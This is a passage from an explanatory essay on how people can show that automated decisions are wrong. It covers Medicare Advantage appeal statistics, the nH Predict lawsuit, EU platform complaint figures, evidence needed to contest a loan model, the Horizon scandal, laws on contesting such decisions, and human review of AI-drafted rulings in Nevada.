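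Insurers reversed denials more often for cheaper kinds of care, which fits this explanation. They reversed 95 per cent of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, where the average stay cost traditional Medicare $16,000. The figure was 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation, at $24,000 a stay, and 36 per cent for long-term hospitals, at $43,000. Three kinds of care are too few to show that cost is the reason, though. HHS OIG, the office of the US health department's inspector general, has suggested an explanation more favourable to insurers: the prospect of outside review makes them read appeals more closely. KFF notes that this might help explain why reversals are less common in two other insurance programmes that don't automatically send upheld denials to an outside reviewer.

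Reviewers also make mistakes, and when few of the appealed decisions are wrong, these mistakes raise the reversal rate above the true error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 appealed denials are wrong, and a reviewer judges nine cases in ten correctly. She will reverse 90 of the wrong denials, but also 90 of the 900 right ones. The reversal rate will be 18 per cent, although only 10 per cent of the denials were wrong. Most of the cases that users win at Appeals Centre Europe are defaults, in which the reviewer doesn't judge the original decision.

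### Wrong on the record and wrong in fact

KFF mentions that denials may also be reversed because the first request lacked documents the insurer needed. Suppose a doctor asks for nursing care for a man who can't stand without help, but forgets to attach the physiotherapist's notes. The insurer denies the request, then approves it after the doctor sends the notes. The denial was wrong in fact, because the man needed the care all along, but it was right on the record at the time, because nothing the insurer had received showed that he did. If the notes had been in the file and nobody had read them, the denial would have been wrong on the record too.

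The man has the same reason to appeal after either mistake, but the insurer has different things to fix. It can prevent the second mistake by reading its files properly, but it can prevent the first only by asking for what is missing before it decides. Pike's agency would also have needed to ask if nothing in its file had hinted at a second Joan Pike. An institution that never asks can make decisions that are right on the record even when many of them are wrong in fact, so it shouldn't get much credit for being right on the record alone.

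The Supreme Court discounted the reversal rates in *Mathews* because the officials whose decisions were reversed had often not seen the evidence that decided the appeal. Claimants could add evidence at any stage, and 30 to 40 per cent of appealed cases involved a new medical examination.

### Checking denials that nobody appealed

Finding out how often unappealed denials are wrong requires checking a sample of them. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), auditors took the prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. They grouped these by how many denials each insurer had issued, drew 250 at random from across the groups, and kept the 247 that qualified. Medical billing specialists compared each file with Medicare's coverage rules. If the answer depended on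 medical need, a doctor read the records, and the auditors accepted that the patient needed the treatment only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

They estimated that 13.3 per cent of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.9 to 19.3 per cent. Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these wrong denials within three months. Every patient in the sample who appealed a wrong denial won. The estimate from the audit's 247 files has a range about ten percentage points wide, compared with more than 88 points from the 2024 appeal figures, although the audit covered an earlier year and fewer insurers.

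The insurers' trade association, AHIP, thought the audit was misleading. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) quotes it as objecting that the auditors had faulted just 33 of the 247 denials, and that insurers approved 95 per cent of requests in 2018. But 33 of 247 is the same 13 per cent that the audit reported, and the confidence interval already allows for the small sample. Citing the approval rate changes the base again, this time to all requests. If insurers deny 5 per cent of requests and 13 per cent of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny fewer than one request in a hundred. That rate is relevant to judging the whole programme, but it is little help to a patient who has just received a denial.

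A better objection is that some of the 33 cases were disagreements about the rule. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's rule on walkers has no such limit. But insurers could add their own criteria as long as these were no more restrictive than Medicare's, and the auditors couldn't always tell whether the regulator would have allowed them. Other cases were plain errors of fact. One insurer refused a Botox treatment, saying it had no information about the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the records were already in its file.

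The auditors worked from the insurers' files, so 13.3 per cent is closer to a measure of denials that were wrong on the record than of denials that were wrong in fact. Their findings also suggest that many reversals at the time had causes other than an error on the record. KFF's figures imply that insurers reversed at least 6 per cent of all their 2019 denials on appeal. The auditors estimated that only 2.8 per cent were both wrong and reversed within three months, with a margin of error reaching up to 5.7 per cent. Some reversals may have come later, and the two sources don't cover exactly the same denials, but new documents and concessions probably explain part of the gap.

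In June 2026, the HHS inspector general (OIG) published two reports on care after a hospital stay, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. They cover requests made in June 2024 to 19 insurers with 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage members. According to *OIG Report Highlights Concerns With IRF Denials, Overturns by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Dehoff, 2026), the second report covers about 19,400 requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 3,200 for long-term hospitals. Both reports separate kinds of care that the annual figures combine. But they mainly give denial and reversal rates rather than new medical reviews of sampled files, so the bounds on how often decisions are wrong remain wide.

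| Care requested | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Wrong at least | Wrong at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term hospital, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

On appeal, insurers reversed skilled nursing denials more than twice as often as long-term hospital denials. The lower bounds on the share of all denials that were wrong are only about four points apart, though, because patients appealed twice as large a share of the hospital denials. HHS OIG concludes from the 95 per cent that insurers at first denied some patients care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern. Both conclusions are reasonable, but neither shows how many of the unappealed denials were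 wrong. To estimate that, doctors would have to review a random sample of them, as they did for the earlier audit.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Half of the skilled nursing requests in the 2026 report went to naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. naviHealth denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's (*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*).

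A company that reverses its decision in 997 of every 1,000 appeals barely separates good appeals from bad ones. The figure is better evidence of how UnitedHealth handles appeals than of how accurate its first decisions are. It also can't show what part software played. The Medicare Rights Center quotes a report by the news outlet STAT that naviHealth uses artificial intelligence to examine people's care needs. But naviHealth's higher denial rate could come from the software, from the instructions it gives its staff, or from differences between its patients and other patients.

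In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court. They allege in the case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, that the company used a flawed algorithm called nH Predict to deny care after hospital stays. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports their allegation that more than 90 per cent of denials were reversed when patients appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that by September 2026, social media posts were describing an AI with a 90 per cent error rate. Even if the allegation is true, the figure covers only the denials that patients appealed. If patients appealed one denial in a hundred and won 90 per cent of the time, anywhere between 0.9 and 99.9 per cent of all denials could have been wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed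 ones were.

UnitedHealth has said nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The case has survived a major challenge, and in March 2026 a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm. Neither step settled whether the algorithm caused anyone to lose care they were entitled to. The documents could be more useful than any reversal rate if they show how often staff departed from the algorithm's predictions and what happened when they did.

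UnitedHealth's latest review of itself doesn't show how often its decisions are wrong either. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, reports that the review found minor problems in how the company's insurance arm develops its medical policies but did not evaluate how the insurer applies them. A reviewer could approve a policy on nursing care without noticing that the insurer had denied that care to a man who couldn't stand.

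The 2022 auditors sampled refused payments as well as prior authorisation denials. One of the refused payments was for a $108 physical therapy bill. When the auditors asked for the file, the insurer discovered that its software had picked the wrong taxpayer number for the clinic, which made the clinic appear to have no contract with the insurer. The insurer told the auditors that the same error might have affected 163 other claims.

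### The EU's 165 million complaints

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that social media users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and that platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. To get a lower bound on the share of wrong decisions, we would have to divide those almost 50 million reversals by all the decisions the platforms made. If they made 10 billion, for example, the share that was wrong could be anything from about 0.5 to 98.8 per cent, even assuming that the platforms judged every complaint correctly, because we don't know how many of the unchallenged decisions were wrong.

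The average also combines very different businesses. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from the platforms' own reports that they reversed 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025. That figure excludes Google Search because it reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. YouTube reversed 9.6 per cent, TikTok 46.2 per cent and the online shop SHEIN 93.5 per cent.

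SHEIN's reversal rate is ten times YouTube's, but its first decisions are not necessarily ten times as bad, even though Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate". A seller whose listing SHEIN removes may be able to win an appeal by sending a missing document. YouTube may receive far more complaints without merit, since it imposed about 1.5 million suspensions on users for making manifestly unfounded ones. But YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, and a platform that dismissed good complaints too readily would also have a low reversal rate and many suspensions.

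Platforms did much worse when disputes reached outside bodies, losing 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 decided in that half-year. Many of those losses were probably defaults.

Reversal rates also depend on what people complain about. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, cites HateAid's tests of platforms, in which 24 per cent of internal complaints succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2 per cent in 2025. Platforms might have become better at removing illegal posts when they were first reported, which would leave only weak cases for the complaint stage. They might also have become worse at handling complaints. HateAid found that platforms removed only 57 per cent of the content it reported as illegal, even after it tried every available remedy. If it was right about which posts were illegal, weak complaints can't fully explain the low success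 rate.

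## What must a person see and prove to overturn an automated decision?

People can't challenge a decision effectively if they don't know what it was based on. Pike knows she didn't earn too much, but unless the agency names the hospital, she can't tell whether it misread her own figures, counted another woman's or applied the wrong limit. Someone refused a loan has a harder problem, because the bank has made a prediction about her that she can't yet prove false.

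Freiesleben and colleagues have tried to define what would show that an automated decision is wrong. They hold each institution to its own standards. For example, a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay should reverse its decision when it learns that it has misjudged one of them.

### Three decisions about one loan

Suppose Nina Marsh applies for a loan. Let *y* be 1 if she would repay it and 0 if she wouldn't. The normatively correct decision, *d\**, is the one that matches the truth:

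*d\** = *y*

The bank can't observe *y* in advance. It has features, *x*, which are measured facts such as her income and debts. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability that someone with those features would repay, and let *τ* be the probability above which the bank lends. The epistemically correct decision is the one those features support:

*d*(*x*) = 1 (lend) if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, otherwise 0 (refuse)

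The bank doesn't know *p*(*x*) either, so it estimates it with a model trained on past loans. It may also have false information about Marsh. If *p̂* is the model and *x̃* the features on file, the actual decision is:

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, otherwise 0

Suppose the bank lends only when the estimated probability of repayment is above 0.80. Of every 100 people with Marsh's features, 70 would repay. The model's estimate for her is 0.72, and Marsh herself would make every payment.

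| Decision | What it depends on | Result for Marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | She would repay | Lend |
| Epistemically correct | The true probability is 0.70 | Refuse |
| Actual | The model's estimate is 0.72 | Refuse |

The bank applied its threshold correctly when it refused Marsh, but she would have repaid. It will also refuse everyone else in her group who would have repaid. Marsh could object that the 0.80 threshold is too strict or that the model is biased, but Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical complaints aside and focus on what the bank believes about her.

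A letter can prove Pike's case. Marsh can't prove with any document that she will repay, so she has to show that the bank misjudged how likely she is to do so, or that other evidence would change its estimate.

### Wrong data, rival models and missing evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is proof that the bank has a feature wrong. Suppose Marsh's file includes a $30,000 debt that belongs to someone else, and removing it raises the model's estimate to 0.88. If the model is accurate for people with her true features, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The bank could reply that the model may be inaccurate for such people, but then it would have to explain why it relies on the model to refuse anyone.

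This should normally be enough. To use it, Marsh has to see the data on file, since she knows only what she entered herself. She also needs what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, a chance to run the model on corrected data. Otherwise she might spend weeks proving that the bank overstated her debt by $500, only to find that the error made no difference to the decision.

The second kind of evidence is disagreement between models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. If the bank repeated the training with different numbers, it could get models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about Marsh. Say it trains 100, of which 60 refuse her and 40 accept her. If refusing her is epistemically correct, 40 models are wrong about her, and if lending is correct, 60 are. So at least 40 per cent are wrong. In general:

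chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about a person ≥ the smaller of the share that accept her and the share that refuse her

This is a good reason to collect more information about Marsh before refusing her. Freiesleben and colleagues think it can justify reversing a decision, but that seems too strong. The 40 per cent describes the bank's way of choosing a model, not this particular refusal. If refusing Marsh is correct, all 60 models that produce a refusal are correct, including the one the bank used. The lower bound also can't exceed 50 per cent, so it can never show that a decision is more likely wrong than right.

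Agreement between models would not prove much either, because the calculation assumes that the data on file are correct. If 100 models all received the hospital's payroll entry, they would probably all stop Pike's payments.

Freiesleben and colleagues call the third kind overruling evidence, meaning a relevant fact that the model didn't consider. For example, Marsh may have paid her rent on time for six years. If 90 of every 100 people with her features and that rental history would repay, her probability of repaying is 0.90 and the bank should lend. If the hospital wages were Pike's own back pay, she would need this kind of evidence to show when she did the work.

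The argument for considering such evidence comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that, with ideal models, more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, but the proof holds only if the threshold is 0.50.

When the bank's cutoff for lending is a 0.80 probability of repayment, more evidence can lead to more mistakes. Suppose 200 similar people apply, of whom 170 would repay. Each has a 0.85 probability of repaying, so the bank lends to all of them and makes 30 mistakes. New evidence splits them into two groups of 100, with 95 people who would repay in the first and 75 in the second. The bank now lends only to the first group. It makes 80 mistakes, because it lends to five people who won't repay and refuses 75 who would.

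The principle still holds if the bank counts costs instead of mistakes. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense for a bank that loses four times as much on a bad loan as on turning away a good customer. If each lost customer costs one unit, the 30 bad loans cost 120 units, while the five bad loans and 75 lost customers cost 95. The extra evidence saves the bank 25 units, but the bank wrongly refuses 75 more people.

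The bank probably has no model that includes rental history, so somebody has to judge how much Marsh's rent receipts matter, and she has to persuade them. She will naturally leave out any missed telephone payments, but the bank can ask about her other bills, so the omission is a poor reason for refusing to look at the receipts. Some people will have no evidence to send, like the applicant Freiesleben and colleagues mention who looks certain to default but will later win the lottery and repay.

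### What an explanation can show

Institutions often offer much less than this. They commonly give a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have produced a different result. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found that it rejected one person's application for 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same application for 1,382, although a bank has no obvious reason to prefer the larger loan.

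The oddity still doesn't show that the refusal was wrong, because the mistake could be the acceptance at 1,382. Suppose a bank lends when the estimated probability of repayment is above 0.50, and the true probabilities for two very similar applicants are 0.20 and 0.26. A bad model doubles both, to 0.40 and 0.52, so the bank refuses the first applicant and accepts the second, when it should have refused both.

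Freiesleben and colleagues show that two other popular methods, LIME and Anchors, have the same limit. LIME approximates the model around a single person with a simple weighted sum. Anchors looks for a combination of features that nearly always produces the same result. These methods can reveal that a model behaves strangely for people like Marsh, but they can't establish that it is wrong about Marsh. We can't tell from the German example how common such behaviour is among real lenders. Its model was right only 68 per cent of the time, while accepting everybody would have been right about 70 per cent of the time.

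Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar view about mistakes in data. They imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio and gave a threshold she knew she already met. Showing her the record would be easier and more reliable.

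A counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination. If an employer's software would have given a man an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has grounds for a challenge without proving that he was a good candidate. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to reverse the decision, and the extra 38 marks might reasonably be enough to start a review.

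Counterfactuals can also help people work out which missing fact to raise. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. The model has presumably learned that vegans often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder, and tends to have too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. He may still lose, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so the prediction could be right even though the reason behind it doesn't fit him.

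### Evidence that people can test

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, compared explanations with access to evidence in 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Among the disputes that had ended, people with at least some evidence about how the system had behaved won 101 of 109, while those with none won one of 11. The quality of the explanation seemed to make little difference. Challengers lost all four cases in which an organisation gave a detailed explanation but no evidence.

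Stewart warns that this doesn't prove that access to evidence wins cases. Lawyers turn away people whose claims they can't prove, and a strong case may persuade a judge to order disclosure. His measure of access also partly reflects how good the challengers' arguments were, because in borderline cases he recorded partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. The results fit the view that explanations are not enough, but 11 cases without evidence are too few to show how much access helps.

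He proposes letting people test the model that made the decision on up to 50 altered versions of their details. In his example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though the result wouldn't entitle her to the job. Huang and Grote want something similar, with a case worker to help people choose their questions. They would also limit the number of queries, because unlimited testing could reveal private information or let somebody copy the model.

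Testing is most useful when the data are right but the model may be wrong. Pike would learn more from a one-page list of the wages the agency counted and who paid them. She could run 50 tests and still not think to remove a job at a hospital she had never heard of.

### The burden of proof and the Horizon cases

Even with all the evidence, a reviewer may not be able to tell who is right. Suppose the hospital has lost its staff records, so the agency has a payroll entry and Pike has only her word. If the burden of proof is on Pike, she must show that the wages aren't hers, and she will probably lose. If it is on the agency, the agency may lose, because the entry gives only a name and a birthday. Robodebt showed what can happen when the burden falls on the person with less access to the facts.

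The British Post Office's Horizon scandal is an even worse example. Horizon was the accounting software in post office branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When it showed that a branch should have more money than it had, the Post Office treated the sub-postmaster as responsible. Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. More than 900 sub-postmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon (Mayer Brown, 2025). Parliament quashed convictions en masse in May 2024.

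Until 2000, anyone in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence in a criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that Parliament then repealed the rule. After that, the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

The prosecution still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, and a defendant could challenge the presumption. EWI, a body for expert witnesses, explains that if she showed the software might have been faulty, the prosecution had to prove it was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that she was unlikely to find this evidence without access to the system. A sub-postmaster could see the shortfall on her screen, but not the engineers' records of faults or the identical complaints from other branches.

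Most computers work properly most of the time, but the presumption that they do is less reliable in court because courts see an unusual selection of cases. Suppose that in one year software faults create false shortfalls at 20 of 10,000 branches, and sub-postmasters steal from 30 others. The software has produced a correct balance at 99.8 per cent of branches, but 20 of the 50 shortfalls, or 40 per cent, are false.

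The convictions resulted from poor disclosure as well as the presumption. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. Even under the older rule, the Post Office might have produced a witness to say that the system worked. Moving the burden of proof onto an institution therefore helps only if someone can check its evidence.

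The government accepts that Horizon exposed a flaw in the presumption. In January 2025 it asked for views on changing the presumption, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Some members of the House of Lords wanted to go further. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and made reasonably challenged computer evidence admissible only if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. Another supporter, Lord Arbuthnot, understood that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He also cited a letter from her describing stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and said that criminal justice still functioned in those countries.

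In May, the committee that writes those rules approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members considered the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. Their concern is reasonable, because a telephone bill that both sides accept doesn't need an engineer's evidence, but the amendment would have admitted unchallenged evidence without that proof. The committee's draft is more modest than the amendment, since it aims to make prosecutors comply with existing conditions for using computer evidence. The next set of rules, made on 29 June, left the relevant part unchanged and the presumption in place.

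American federal judges have considered a different approach. Under a proposal in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), courts would screen machine output before trial much as they screen expert testimony, so the side relying on the output would have to show that it was reliable. The committee held the proposal back for further study in May 2026. Utah had adopted its own rule on machine-generated evidence that March.

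### What the law now provides

Most automated decisions never reach a criminal court, and several statutes give people rights they can use earlier. The main EU statutes are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Britain has the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and in the United States, Minnesota's consumer privacy act is unusually detailed.

| Law | Correct the facts | Get an explanation | Get another look |
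|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some fully automated decisions |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes | No |
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for significant fully automated decisions |
| Minnesota's privacy act | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the data were wrong |

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them and, for fully automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit company claimed the details were trade secrets, it had to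 show them to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. That resembles a counterfactual explanation, which Freiesleben and colleagues show can't establish that a decision was wrong. The copy of her data would probably help Pike more, because it should include the hospital's payroll entry. Another article entitles her to have that entry corrected. But an organisation normally has a month to answer a request for data, and Pike's payments stop after fourteen days.

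Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious effects. When a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, she can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. When legislation authorises the decision, as benefit rules might in Pike's case, that legislation must include suitable safeguards. The Article doesn't specify what a person has to prove or when she should win. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it could be read to require what-if access and a chance to submit missing evidence. That reading would make the right far more useful, but the court has not adopted it.

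Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions with serious effects that rely on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most that assess creditworthiness. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organisation using the system must describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Article 86 gives the person no right to correct anything or to have the decision made again. Pike's agency might not even owe her an explanation, since a fixed rule that compares names and birthdays may not count as AI under the Act.

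SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026 after the EU agreed to delay parts of it. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is outside the postponed chapter on high-risk systems, so it appears to apply already. But it depends on that chapter to define which systems are high-risk, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the relevant group of systems. Someone who asks for an explanation before then may face an argument about whether the right exists yet.

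Britain's 2025 Act made it easier for organisations to automate decisions, but kept protections for people affected by significant ones. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, contest it, and have a human intervene. These protections apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the original decision. If an official had clicked to approve Pike's match, the agency could claim that the protections don't cover her, and she would have to argue that the click wasn't meaningful involvement.

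American rules are narrower. Federal law entitles people who are refused credit to the main reasons and lets them dispute errors in their credit reports. Stewart objects that the law doesn't let them find out whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the lender's answer. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software, but as Stewart notes, an applicant can't use an audit's average across all applicants to challenge her own rejection.

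Minnesota's act, in force since July 2025, is closer to what Pike needs. When automated profiling contributes to a decision about, for example, housing, insurance or a job, a person can question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data used. If the data were wrong, the person can have them corrected and the decision reconsidered. But the act doesn't help Pike, because it applies to businesses and not to government agencies.

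## Do human and AI reviewers catch factual errors?

A right to human review helps Pike only if the reviewer notices what the software got wrong. Suppose she asks for a review, and the official who opens her file sees a confirmed match and a draft letter upholding the decision. He may approve the letter just because he trusts the matching software. This tendency to accept a system's output because a machine produced it, sometimes despite contrary evidence, is called automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision made this way is in effect automated, even though a person signs it.

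### How a check becomes a formality

Pike's official may not have enough time. If he has four minutes for each file and it takes twenty to reach the hospital's payroll office, he won't call. He may also lack the evidence, and an extra hour won't help him if his screen shows the result of the match but not the attendance sheet from her job-search course.

The draft letter also influences him through anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to move towards the first figure or answer they see. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cites a 2006 study in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentencing decisions towards random numbers, including, in one experiment, numbers they had rolled on dice themselves. It is more reasonable for Pike's official to be influenced by a draft letter, because the letter gives reasons.

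Some reviewers see the problem but can't act on it. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even reviewers with formal authority may hesitate to override the software, since they would be responsible if they turned out to be wrong but could blame the software if they approved a wrong result.

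### What experiments on human oversight have found

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green set out the best-known critique in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the checking the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

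Later research supports his doubts about checking. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, which the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced group rated about 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most useful, that group rated about 46 per cent correctly. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

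*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a risk score that didn't make their decisions more accurate. But people don't always defer. The paper also cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. This doesn't show that the judges caught the tool's mistakes, because they could have been rejecting good recommendations along with bad ones.

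Much of this evidence comes from artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, but larger tests in working institutions have begun. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with only generic training, or no assistant. Judges with the targeted training were more likely to adopt the assistant. This shows that training can change how judges work, but a judge can use a tool often without getting better at spotting its errors.

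The radiologists in the mammogram experiment also had only the image and the suggestion. Their results, like Green's critique, therefore apply less to a reviewer who hears from the person affected and has time to check what that person says.

### Nevada's AI-drafted rulings

Nevada's unemployment appeals come close to that better arrangement. When the state refuses someone unemployment benefits, she can appeal to a referee, an official who hears witnesses and issues a written decision. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*, new claims rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000 when the pandemic closed the state's casinos and hotels, and the backlog of appeals passed 40,000. The state's employment agency, DETR, began working with Google in September 2023 on a system to draft the referees' rulings.

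The referee still holds the hearing. The system then analyses the transcript and documents, compares them with the relevant law, and drafts a ruling. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the referee signs the draft if they agree with it. If not, they revise it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

The state approved the contract in August 2024 and hoped to launch within months. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the contract required 90 per cent of the system's rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed both problems, but that teaching the system to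 rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought". In March 2026 the launch was still a few weeks away, and the project's total cost had reached $2.6 million.

The agency's best argument is that delay is also unjust. Someone who wins her appeal after eight months may already have lost her flat. In 2017 injured American veterans were waiting an average of five to seven years for their benefit appeals to end, and an estimated 7 per cent died while waiting. Nevada's referees also know their cases in a way that Pike's official doesn't. Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that the referees had taken part in the hearing, "so they know what they're looking for".

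Critics doubt that the agency can save time and still check the rulings properly. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the time savings happen only "if the review is very cursory". The agency's figures partly support her. In 2025 Stanfield said a referee might spend three to five minutes checking a draft. In 2026 a spokesperson said the check took 10 to 30 minutes, on top of about five for the system to produce the ruling. Stanfield also said a very simple determination took about 15 minutes to write by hand, so the system might save no time on those.

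The time savings come from long cases, in which a hearing can last five hours and writing the decision can take up to a day. But a referee who spends 30 minutes on the draft can't reread the whole transcript, and the system is most likely to leave something out when a case has many witnesses and documents. The referee's memory of the hearing helps, but less if she has heard twenty other cases since.

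Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, adds in The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster* that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will seem to be the cause of delays. The agency investigates disagreements, which is a good way to find faults in the system, but this could add to the pressure on referees to approve drafts if they have to explain themselves only when they disagree.

A missed error may be hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the system invents a resignation letter and the referee signs the ruling, a judge may have to accept that the claimant resigned. State senator Dina Neal objects that the agency doesn't need claimants' consent to process their appeals this way.

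A system that meets the 90 per cent requirement could leave claimants better or worse off. If it gets 100 of 1,000 drafts wrong and referees catch 60 of the errors, the agency will issue 40 wrong rulings. That would be an improvement if referees working alone got 70 wrong, but worse if they got 20 wrong. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation at the US Department of Labor, said agencies should use such tools only after establishing that the tools are at least as good as a human. Nevada would also need to compare referees who use the system with referees who don't, because the rulings claimants receive depend on both the system and the referee.

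Reports of early success are hard to rely on. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claimed that decisions took up to 75 per cent less time and had become significantly more consistent. Route Fifty also described the system as already in use in May 2025. If the launch was still to come in March 2026, those claims can't describe its normal operation. The agency also didn't need the system to clear most of its backlog, which had fallen far below 40,000 by 2024. Sewell said that year that fewer than 5,000 cases remained, while The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* put the number that summer at more than 10,000.

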